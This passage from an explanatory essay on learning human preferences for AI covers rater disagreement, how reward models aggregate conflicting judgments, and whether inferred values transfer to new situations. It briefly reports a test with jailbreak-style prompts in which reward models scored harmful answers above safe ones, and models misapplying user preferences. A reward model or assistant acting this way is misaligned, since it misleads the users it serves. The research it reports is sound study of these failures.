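| The color of the cup | No | No | Ignore it |
| Whether the coffee is fair trade | No | Yes | Unclear |

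In the last row, Mara may not notice the label, may not be willing to pay extra for her principles, or may only be saying what sounds good. We can't tell which by watching her buy more coffee from the same board. We could point out the label, or make the fair-trade coffee cost the same as the other, and see whether her choice changes.

Agreement between methods is the strongest evidence, provided the methods are likely to fail for different reasons. Asking Mara the same question in two wordings adds little if both times she gives the answer she thinks we want. The evidence is more convincing if she leaves the last tea bag when nobody is watching, later mentions rudeness without prompting, and is annoyed when a colleague takes the last one.

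Developers can check a feature such as answer length in similar ways. They can test whether length helps predict raters' verdicts on new prompts, ask raters whether it should count, and show them pairs in which one answer is longer but adds no information. If raters say length shouldn't count but still choose the padded answers, developers have good grounds for treating length as a frame. If raters choose longer answers only when the extra text is useful, the reward model needs to represent usefulness, and length is a poor substitute for it.

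## What does disagreement in human feedback mean?

Raters disagree even when developers have settled which differences between answers matter. Suppose 100 people each compare the same two answers once, anonymously, and 50 choose each answer. Everyone may have been unsure and might have chosen differently an hour later, in which case the developer can average over more judgments. Or half the raters might always choose the first answer and the other half the second, in which case it may be better to give different users different answers. It's also possible that nobody had a preference and they clicked one because the form required it. Then the developer should ask a better question or drop the comparison.

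### Three quantities behind one vote

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which kinds of data can separate these cases. In their model, a rater who looks at a pair of answers prefers the first (+1), prefers the second (−1), or has no strict preference (0). The last category covers ties, refusals and answers she can't compare. If the form doesn't let her say so, she tosses a fair coin. Let m be the average score a rater would give if she judged the same pair many times. Three quantities then describe the whole group:

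- The *average preference*, μ, is the mean of m across raters. It equals the share who choose the first answer minus the share who choose the second.
- *Persistent disagreement*, τ, is the variance of m across raters.
- The *share with no strict preference*, α, is the probability that a response is 0.

A 50/50 vote fits all three extremes:

| What is going on | μ | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater prefers each answer half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
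| Half always prefer the first answer and half the second | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody ever has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 |

It also fits any mixture of them. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous votes determine μ exactly but constrain α and τ only by α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². These limits are tighter when the vote is lopsided. If 90 percent choose the first answer, μ is 0.8, so α is at most 0.2 and τ at most 0.36. Collecting more anonymous votes doesn't narrow these ranges.

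Raters who have no preference may not be equally likely to choose either answer. Suppose 20 percent of raters prefer the first answer, 40 percent prefer the second, and the other 40 percent have no preference and click whichever comes first. The first answer gets 60 percent of the votes, although twice as many people prefer the second. Developers can prevent this error by randomizing the order, but raters without a preference might also choose the longer or more confidently worded answer.

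### Asking the same person twice

Disagreement persists across repeated judgments. If we score each verdict +1 or −1, two verdicts disagree when their product is −1, so the probability of disagreement is (1 − m)/2, where m is the average product.

Verdicts from two different raters are independent, so their average product is μ × μ. When one rater judges the pair twice, her average product is m². Across raters, the mean of m² is μ² + τ, because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This gives

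- disagreement between two raters: (1 − μ²) / 2
- disagreement of a rater with herself: (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

The difference between them is τ/2.

Suppose the vote is 50/50, and 10 percent of raters change their verdict when they see the pair again. Two different raters disagree 50 percent of the time. The gap between these rates is 40 percentage points, and persistent disagreement is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the disagreement is lasting. If 50 percent had changed their verdict instead, persistent disagreement would be zero, and we still couldn't tell whether the raters were unsure or had no preference.

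The derivation assumes that a rater's second verdict doesn't depend on her first. If raters tossed a coin the first time and then repeated their answers from memory, they would never disagree with themselves, and we would mistake their guesses for a complete and lasting split among raters. Raters who interpret "helpful" differently also increase τ, so lasting disagreement isn't necessarily about values.

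A developer can use this result without collecting many judgments of each pair, because the formula also holds for averages across pairs. For example, one rater could judge each of 1,000 different pairs twice, and a second rater could judge each pair once. The average gap between the two kinds of disagreement is half the average persistent disagreement. If the rates were again 50 and 10 percent, the estimated average persistent disagreement would be 0.8, give or take about 0.07. This would show how much of the disagreement in a data set is persistent, but not which pairs the persistent disagreement comes from.

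### Letting raters decline

A "no preference" button measures α directly. If 30 percent of raters choose the first answer, 30 percent choose the second and 40 percent decline, α is 0.4. τ could still be anything from 0 to 0.6, because the 60 percent who chose an answer may have lasting views or may have been unsure. Developers need both repeats and the button to learn all three quantities.

If raters have a single button for declining to choose, the developer can't tell whether a rater thinks the answers are equally good or can't compare them. Saravanan and colleagues show that separating these cases takes two buttons. If raters see the same pair twice and can decline both times, the developer can also learn whether the same people decline each time.

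Classifying a single pair with confidence takes a lot of data. Suppose the developer sets a threshold for τ and another for α, and each true value is at least 0.2 away from its threshold. By Saravanan and colleagues' formula, about 15,300 ordinary verdicts, 3,800 repeated pairs of verdicts and 240 verdicts with the button guarantee a 95 percent chance of putting both values on the correct side, even in the worst case. In their simulations, 512 ordinary verdicts and at most 64 of each other kind were enough to decide reliably whether to average, personalize or ask again. But they generated all their data from the model itself, so the simulations test the mathematics and not whether real raters behave as the model assumes.

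### How reward models settle disagreements

Most developers fit a single reward model to everyone's comparisons, even when people disagree. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) work out how the fitted scores combine conflicting judgments. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as the person's identity, criterion or mood.

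They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If the chatbot were trained with a reward model fitted to everyone's feedback, it would learn to leave the grants out. This would slightly improve the answers for most students but could badly hurt the ones who need the money.

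Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with hidden context, the usual Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule. Each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it, and the option with the most points wins.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that reward model training ranks options in Borda order, which is the order of their average win rates against the other options. Training adjusts the scores until each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted average, so ranking options by score also ranks them by their actual averages. The proof assumes unlimited data and lets every option have its own score, so a real reward model follows the Borda order only approximately.

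Suppose raters compare three answers, and every pair comes up equally often:

| Raters | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

B wins, although 60 percent of raters prefer A to B. The fitted scores put B about 0.3 points above A, and so predict that 58 percent of people prefer B.

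A may also be better on average. Suppose these are the raters' utilities:

| Raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 40% | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 7.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

A reward model that ranked answers by average utility would put A first by a wide margin. But the same rankings fit utilities of 6, 5 and 0 for the larger group and 0, 10 and 5 for the smaller one. The averages for A and B are then 3.6 and 7, so B is better. If raters always choose the answer they value more, their comparisons are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

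The two orders agree when hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every option. They can differ when some options divide people more than others. Borda count then gives less weight to extreme utilities. This hurts the students who need the grants, but it would also limit the influence of a small group with extreme views.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang study how much average utility this can lose in the worst case. Halpern and colleagues report that with one comparison per rater, every method can fall far short of the best possible average, because one comparison gives so little information. They also report that the worst case gets worse as raters choose more reliably, because reliable choices reveal less about how strong a preference is.

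### The influence of the other answers

C is nobody's favorite, but its share of the answers that the developer samples for comparison determines whether A or B wins. B wins because it always beats C, while A beats C only 60 percent of the time. If C made up less than a fifth of the sampled answers, A would win. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so C's share may depend on how many paraphrases of it the model happens to generate. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

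*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. It estimated how much each group of respondents valued each option, then calculated the Borda ranking under different assumptions about how often each option came up. The ranking could change for 306 questions, and the top option could change for 136 of those.

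Raters can also exploit the rule by lying about their rankings. If the 60 percent who prefer A pretended to rank C above B, B's average would drop to 0.8 points and C's would rise to 1.0, so A would win with its unchanged 1.2.

Some developers collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule. An option's rank now depends on how many others it beats by majority, so A wins. If the disagreement is lasting, discarding minority judgments also changes whose preferences the model follows, though it may look like just removing noise.

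### Predicting a range of scores

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean and a spread. The probability that answer A beats answer B depends on the difference between their means divided by their combined spread. A wide spread suggests that hidden context strongly affects how people judge that answer.

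They tested this on a data set from Anthropic in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The training data did not show which criterion applied to each comparison. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers and how much from hidden context. The method detected that information was missing when they combined the halves. The answers then accounted for just 53 percent of the variation, compared with 89 percent in a model trained only on the helpfulness half and 77 percent in one trained only on the harmlessness half.

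They also used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 percent of these prompts. The rate fell to 13 percent when the researchers used a second version of the new method and judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its range. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only slightly, from 68 to 66 percent. The improvement came from using the low scores, because without them the same model preferred the harmful answer 32 percent of the time.

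An answer may get a wide range of scores because raters disagree, use different criteria or guess. Developers can use the method to decide where to look, but they need other data to find the reason.

### Choosing among three answers

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove that one anonymous choice between two answers from each person is not enough to learn the mix of preferences in a population. Suppose half of users have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half. If someone in the first half has an 80 percent chance of choosing an answer, someone in the second half has a 20 percent chance, so every pair splits 50/50. The developer can't tell whether users differ over length, over tone or over nothing.

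Choices from three answers can reveal the difference. Suppose the answers are short, medium and long, and each step in length is worth two points to half the users and minus two points to the rest:

| Answers on offer | Half like length, half dislike it | Nobody cares about length |
|---|---|---|
| Short, long | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Medium, long | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Short, medium, long | 44%, 12%, 44% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

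When users have strong but opposite tastes, few choose the medium answer, because it is hardly anyone's favorite. Chidambaram and colleagues use the theorem of Jeremy Fox and colleagues mentioned earlier to show that one choice per person from three or more answers can identify the whole mix of preferences. This requires varied features, a reward that is a weighted sum of those features, and noise that follows the Luce rule. The answers a person sees must also be unrelated to her tastes, a condition that fails if the system already personalizes them.

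In their test, simulated users with three personality types, two of them exact opposites, each made one choice among phrases. The researchers grouped the users by their choices and trained a language model for each group. When users chose from three phrases, the best model for each of the opposite types predicted that type's preferences 58 percent of the time. When they chose from two, the figures were 52 and 55 percent. For the third type, accuracy was slightly higher with two phrases (65 percent) than with three (63 percent). Models trained with far more data and the users' true types reached 71 to 77 percent, so a third option helped but left most of the problem unsolved.

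As with pairs, one choice per person still can't show whether tastes last.

### Knowing who gave each judgment

Halpern and colleagues report that, under similar conditions, two comparisons from each person can also be enough to identify the mix of preferences. The comparisons can differ. In the length example, each user could compare a short answer with a long one on two different prompts. If half of users like length and half dislike it, about 96 percent would choose the same length both times. If nobody cares about length, only half would. Because both comparisons involve length, they can replace a repeated question, and the second choice shows whether the taste carries over from one prompt to the next.

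The developer only needs to know that the same person made both judgments, not who that person is. Learning each individual's preferences takes much more data. Chidambaram and colleagues note that the number of varied comparisons per person has to grow with the number of features in the reward model, which may be in the thousands.

Shirali and colleagues ask what information about raters adds when the goal is one model that maximizes the average reward across users. Suppose half of users score answer A four points above B, and the other half score B one point above A, so A leads by 1.5 points on average. The first half choose A 98 percent of the time and the second half 27 percent, so A gets 63 percent of the votes. From that share, the usual formula estimates A's lead at only about 0.5 points, because even a very strong preference can't raise someone's chance of choosing A above 100 percent.

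If the data link two judgments by the same person, the developer can approximately correct for this. Shirali and colleagues train a second model to predict how someone's choice in one comparison relates to her choice in another. They use it to estimate how often a person shown the same pair twice would choose A both times. This shows how much users' preferences differ, as the repeats that Saravanan and colleagues recommend do, but nobody has to judge a pair twice.

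The developer can get an exact answer if someone from every type of user judges each pair. In the example, both raters choose A 26.4 percent of the time and both choose B 1.3 percent of the time, so when they agree, the odds are about 20 to 1 in favor of A. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, which is the sum of the two types' leads (4 − 1), and half of that is the correct average of 1.5. But the developer has to discard the 72 percent of cases where the raters disagree.

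Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is hard to avoid for a standard class of methods that train the language model directly on comparisons. If there are more than three types of user, any method in this class that finds the correct average must ignore every case of disagreement. A developer can instead train a separate reward model for each type and average the models' scores. This uses all the data, but it requires more training and storage, and the developer has to know each rater's type.

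They tested the agreement method on simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous judgments ranked two answers in the same order as the true average 89.6 percent of the time, and one trained on unanimous verdicts matched that order 93.9 percent of the time. To get unanimous verdicts, they resampled the simulated raters' choices for each pair until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

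### What the extra information costs

| What developers collect | Main costs |
|---|---|
| Repeated judgments | Developers cover fewer new prompts, and raters may remember their first answer |
| Rater identifiers | Raters lose some anonymity, and each must judge at least two comparisons |
| Choices or rankings of three or more answers | Raters have more to read, and a third answer may change how they compare the other two |
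| A "no preference" button | Developers get fewer usable verdicts, and raters may click it to avoid a hard decision |

The button for ties also requires a different formula, because the usual one allows only two outcomes. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses one that gives ties their own probability.

Developers don't have to repeat comparisons for every prompt. Saravanan and colleagues have in mind a large set of ordinary comparisons and a smaller set with repeats. The plan for 1,000 pairs described above would need 3,000 judgments, or 3 percent of a data set of 100,000.

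Developers may also have some of the information already. When they split rankings into pairs and pool the pairs anonymously, they lose what the full rankings show about the mix of preferences. Keeping each ranking whole takes almost no extra effort. Recording how long a rater took to decide is also easy and may help show how strong her preference was, though a slow decision could mean either that she was nearly indifferent or that the answers were long.

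## Do inferred values carry over to new situations?

Repeating a question can show whether a person's view lasts, but an AI system mostly has to act for her in situations she hasn't faced yet. The learnability guarantees apply only when the new situations come from the same distribution as the old ones. Experiments can test how accurate predictions are outside that distribution, but it is harder to test whether a system that predicts someone's choices has learned what she values.

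### Choices or written instructions

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared two ways of telling an AI agent what one wants. In the study, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. The subjects then chose from 13 new pairs, mostly variations on the first set, such as the same lotteries with prizes ten times larger. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, saw a subject's first 13 choices, and another saw only her instructions. The agents' picks could determine her bonus, so she had a reason to write clearly.

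| What the AI knew about the subject | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote after seeing her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The instructions raised the AI's accuracy by six percentage points over having no information about the subject, and the choices raised it by nine. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder pairs. Easy choices reveal little because almost everyone makes the same ones. A standard economic model with one number for each subject's risk aversion predicted 75 percent of choices correctly, which is not significantly different from the AI's accuracy with the same choices.

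On the hard pairs, the AI that saw the choices was right 69 percent of the time. Some of the remaining errors were probably unavoidable. Ellis and Huang based most of these pairs on lotteries from Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, in which many students changed their answers within minutes.

The subjects seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546 and worked about as well as the choices. Claude's success shows that these preferences can be put into words, but Claude wrote its instructions by studying the choices, and the subjects may not have known what to write.

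Choices had the largest advantage for people who depart from expected utility in a way that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Suppose Mara takes a sure $30 over an 80 percent chance of $40, but takes a 20 percent chance of $40 over a 25 percent chance of $30. If u is her utility for money and u(0) = 0, her two choices imply that

u(30) > 0.8 × u(40) and 0.2 × u(40) > 0.25 × u(30).

Multiplying the second inequality by four gives 0.8 × u(40) > u(30), which contradicts the first.

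Ellis and Huang gave each subject four chances to show a reversal of this general kind, and three-quarters showed at least one. For those who showed none, choices and instructions worked about equally well. Each additional reversal was associated with a 4.1-point drop in accuracy for the instructions and a 2.6-point drop for the choices. People who show these reversals may have more to explain, since they would have to describe how they treat probabilities as well as how they value money.

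Subjects were poor judges of which method worked better for them. The agent based on their choices was more accurate for 46 percent of subjects, and the agent based on their instructions was more accurate for 28 percent. The two tied for the rest. When subjects had to pick one agent, only 56 percent of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. On average, those who picked the instructions believed that the instructions were the better guide, although their choices were actually more accurate.

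An assistant that has both kinds of information must also decide which to follow when they conflict. In such cases, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. Two assistants with the same information about a person could therefore make different decisions for her.

### When a value and a surface feature go together

The new lotteries were similar to the old ones. Preferences are harder to carry over when two explanations fit all the old choices but predict different new ones. Suppose Mara always picks doctors who take time to explain her options, and all of them have been family doctors. She now has to choose between a specialist who explains things well and a family doctor who rushes. An assistant will recommend the specialist if it has inferred that she values explanations, or the family doctor if it has inferred that she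 likes family doctors.

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test from cases like this in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They show a language model 5, 20 or 40 choices an imaginary user made between two AI agents. The user always prefers the agent with one value and one superficial feature, such as avoiding harm and using formal language, to the agent with a different value and the opposite feature, such as justice and informal language. The model then predicts the user's choice when the features switch sides. In this example, the agent that avoids harm would now use informal language, and the agent that values justice would use formal language.

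On average, nine models predicted the choice that fits the value in only 30 percent of cases, and all nine scored below 50 percent. The larger models did slightly worse than the smaller ones.

The models could not have determined from the examples which prediction was right. Let a be how much more the user likes one value than the other, and b how much more she likes one feature than the other. In every example, one option has both advantages, so her choice shows only that a + b is positive. Her choice in the test depends on whether a is greater than b. More examples of the same kind can't help, and the models followed the value 31 percent of the time after 5 examples and 30 percent after 40. A single example with the features switched would have been more useful than all of them, because it would have shown whether a is greater than b.

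The 30 percent therefore measures the models' assumptions when the data leave the question open. It is not an error rate, because a user might care more about formal language. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the choice that fits the value isn't always reasonable, and that a perfect correlation is a worst case. Most of us would still guess that avoiding harm matters more to people than formality. That guess is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the models' predictions mostly followed the opposite assumption.

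Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the figure to only 33 percent. This result is more worrying because the models had been told which explanation to use. They did well on a related task in which Ashkinaze and colleagues named the values for them, so the difficulty seems to be working out which value a set of choices reflects. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the figure to 25 percent, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the superficial features.

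All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and there seem to be no published scores for newer models on this test. *PairPref* (2026), a more recent benchmark, tests a related skill, judging when a known preference applies. Eight models answered a user in pairs of situations. In each pair, only one situation called for using the preference, but the models used it in both in 71 to 92 percent of the pairs analyzed. In one example, the system knows that the user insists on single-origin coffee poured by hand, and the user asks what to buy from a market stall that serves coffee from an urn. One model said to skip the urn and wait for another shop, although the request called for choosing from what was there.

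Some models could recognize the right replies but not write them. The best model got both situations right in 66 percent of pairs when selecting a reply, but no model got above 18 percent when writing one.

### Structured and flexible models of choice

One way to make predictions carry over to new situations is to build a theory of how people choose into the model. The alternative is to train a flexible model to detect patterns in the choices, which requires more data. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on 9,831 choices between gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier collection.

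They used neural networks but restricted what some of them could learn. One network had to follow expected utility, though it could learn any curve for the utility of money. Another had to follow prospect theory, in which people also distort probabilities. An unrestricted network could let the value of one gamble depend on the other. Peterson and colleagues trained the networks on about 9,000 problems and tested them on the rest:

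| Model | Problems where it predicted the more popular gamble |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | 82.3% |
| Mixture of simple theories | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.8% |

The mixture switches between two utility curves and two ways of treating probabilities, depending on both gambles in the choice. It did about as well as the unrestricted network and needed less data. With only as much data as earlier experiments had collected, theories designed by people generally beat the flexible networks. But the test problems came from the same broad collection as the training problems, so these results don't show what happens when the kind of gamble changes.

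In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) tested whether inferred values carry over to new situations, using data on 44 groups of people from 14 earlier papers. The data recorded the sure amount that each person considered as good as a given lottery. Within a single group, a flexible method called a random forest predicted these amounts with errors about 6 percent smaller, on average, than those of prospect theory.

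Prospect theory overtook the random forest when Andrews and colleagues fitted each method to one group and used it to predict another. They compared each method's error with the smallest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted to the second group. In 90 percent of cases, prospect theory's error was between 1.02 and 2.62 times that benchmark, while the random forest's was between 1.02 and 6.42 times.

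Andrews and colleagues attribute the random forest's worse performance to the change in lotteries rather than to quirks it had learned from the first group of people. When they repeated the comparison with groups from 30 countries who had all priced nearly the same lotteries, the methods had almost identical errors.

Suppose all we know is that Mara values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A very simple flexible model predicts that she will value every lottery at $3, even one that pays $20 one time in ten and $10 otherwise, although she can't get less than $10 from it. An expected utility model fitted to her $3 valuation estimates how much she dislikes risk and predicts that she will value the second lottery at just under $11.

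The random forest did worst when every lottery in the first group had the same two prizes and only the odds varied. Its errors were then about five and a half times those of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times otherwise. A developer who collects feedback on only one type of prompt could have the same problem, however many prompts there are. Covering more types helps, as fitting the methods to three groups of lotteries instead of one narrowed the gap between the random forest and prospect theory.

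Researchers can also use a structured theory to apply what they have learned from other people. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) predicted an experiment's results without fitting the theories to them, instead drawing each theory's parameters from a range based on earlier studies. For lotteries over gains, prospect theory kept 66 percent of the predictive improvement it achieves when fitted to the data. Expected utility kept 85 percent of its improvement, which was smaller to begin with. But a third theory, in which people especially dislike outcomes that disappoint them, kept only 3 percent, so a theory's structure doesn't guarantee that past estimates will be useful. The earlier estimates were also less useful for predicting choices over losses than over gains.

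### Stating the context first

Nobody has a formula like expected utility for how preferences between answers to open-ended questions should change with the situation. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that the same user may want one kind of answer when exploring a topic casually and another when making an important decision. One response is to give the reward model a description of the context as an input.

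*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, by Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, divides the problem into inferring the context and judging the answers in that context. Suppose a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The essay is for a nutrition class, where an answer about vitamins is really 2 points better than one about restaurant profits. A reward model given that context scores the vitamins answer 1.5 points higher, an error of 0.5. If the model wrongly infers that the essay is for a business competition, it scores the profits answer 1 point higher. The wrong context shifts its estimate by 2.5 points, bringing the total error to 3. Pitis and colleagues prove that the total error can never exceed the sum of the error from judging the answers and the error from inferring the context.

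To test the second part, they used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses which answer is better. Without the context, a reward model can do no better than chance. With a short statement of what mattered, an ordinary reward model was correct 87 percent of the time, and a version trained on such examples reached 98.5 percent. People agreed with 97 percent of the intended answers in a sample of 100.

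The first part looks harder. Pitis and colleagues also tested the trained model on people's choices between real chatbot answers. It matched 77 percent of them with no context, 78 percent when GPT-4 guessed the context from the prompt and the two answers, and 91 percent when GPT-4 also saw which answer the person had chosen. The last figure is inflated because GPT-4's description of the context could give away the choice, but it shows how much a good description might add.

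Models also sometimes ignored the context. When the context was a request for deliberately bad answers, the trained model's verdicts on these conversations still matched the original ones 52 percent of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo's did so 39 percent of the time.

One description of a person can sometimes help predict their choices across many prompts. Pitis and colleagues invented five users and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each of them. It then wrote a profile of each user from some of those choices. Without a profile, a reward model correctly predicted 53 percent of the users' other choices. This rose to 64 percent with a profile based on two choices, 76 percent with one based on 32, and 80 percent with the researchers' original description of the user. These users never changed their minds or misread an answer, so real people would probably be harder to predict.

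### Predicting choices and recovering values

All the results so far measure how well a system predicts what people choose, so a perfect score would require predicting their mistakes too. For instance, Peterson and colleagues' mixture model includes a fixed probability that people pick a gamble even when its best outcome is worse than the other gamble's worst outcome. This improves the model's predictions, but people wouldn't want an assistant to pick the worse gamble for them at the same rate.

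Shah and colleagues' simulations showed that better predictions of behavior can come with worse estimates of what people want. Data from real people can show the same pattern. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues) uses a model from cognitive science in which people have only a rough sense of how good each option is. They also make quick, error-prone comparisons of one attribute at a time, then choose the option that looks best given both kinds of evidence. This can produce an attraction effect without any change in what people value, because seeing an option clearly beat a decoy on every attribute is evidence that the option is good.

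One data set that De Peuter and colleagues used came from a study in which people saw two voting districts and chose the more compact one. In the same study, small groups of people had ranked larger sets of districts. De Peuter and colleagues inferred scores from the choices and checked whether ordering the districts by score matched those rankings. On their measure of agreement, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

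| Model | Error in predicting new choices | Agreement with separate rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, the usual formula | 3,432 | 0.162 |
| Flexible model, in which the options shift the weights on features | 3,305 | 0.286 |
| Cognitive model | 3,371 | 0.622 |
| Cognitive and flexible models combined | 3,276 | 0.525 |

The flexible model predicted new choices better than the cognitive model did, but its scores agreed with the rankings less than half as well. The combined model did well on both measures.

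There were only six sets of rankings, and they concerned judgments about shapes, which may be simpler than judgments about values. De Peuter and colleagues also had to specify roughly which kinds of error were likely before the cognitive model's scores would match the rankings. The better agreement came partly from these assumptions about people, not only from the choices.

Researchers can make a similar check by asking people about their values directly. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model scored people on 19 values after casual conversations, and the researchers compared its scores with the people's own survey answers. On a six-point scale, the scores were identical 30 percent of the time and within a point of each other 64 percent of the time. Two sets of random scores would give about 17 and 44 percent. The model had particular trouble with values that never came up in conversation.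 But survey answers can be wrong too, and the model sometimes did better than the survey on ambiguous questions.

Looking inside an accurate model may not reveal which of its predictions reflect mistakes. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* argues that turning a predictive model into an equally accurate one that people can interpret is sometimes computationally intractable. We therefore need a test that scores predictions and inferred values separately.

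Such a test could start from Mara's two choices between $30 and $40. The second choice is the same as the first with an extra step. A wheel leaves her with nothing three times out of four, and otherwise she chooses between the sure $30 and the 80 percent chance of $40. An experimenter could explain this to a random half of the subjects, ask the other half to reconsider without an explanation, and let everyone revise their choices. One AI might best predict the original choices, and another the choices people make after the explanation. If the explanation changes many choices and the second AI predicts the new ones without having seen any like them, that AI has probably learned more than the first about what people value. If people keep their original choices after understanding the explanation, we have less reason to call those choices mistakes.

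Developers could test a reward model in the same way. If raters favor confident answers, developers could give a random half of them a list of each answer's factual errors before they judge it. A reward model trained only on verdicts given without the list may predict the other half's verdicts very well. If it fails to predict the verdicts of raters who saw the list, it has learned to reward confidence where people wanted accuracy. This test also needs a normative assumption, that people judge better when they know about the errors, but few raters would dispute it.
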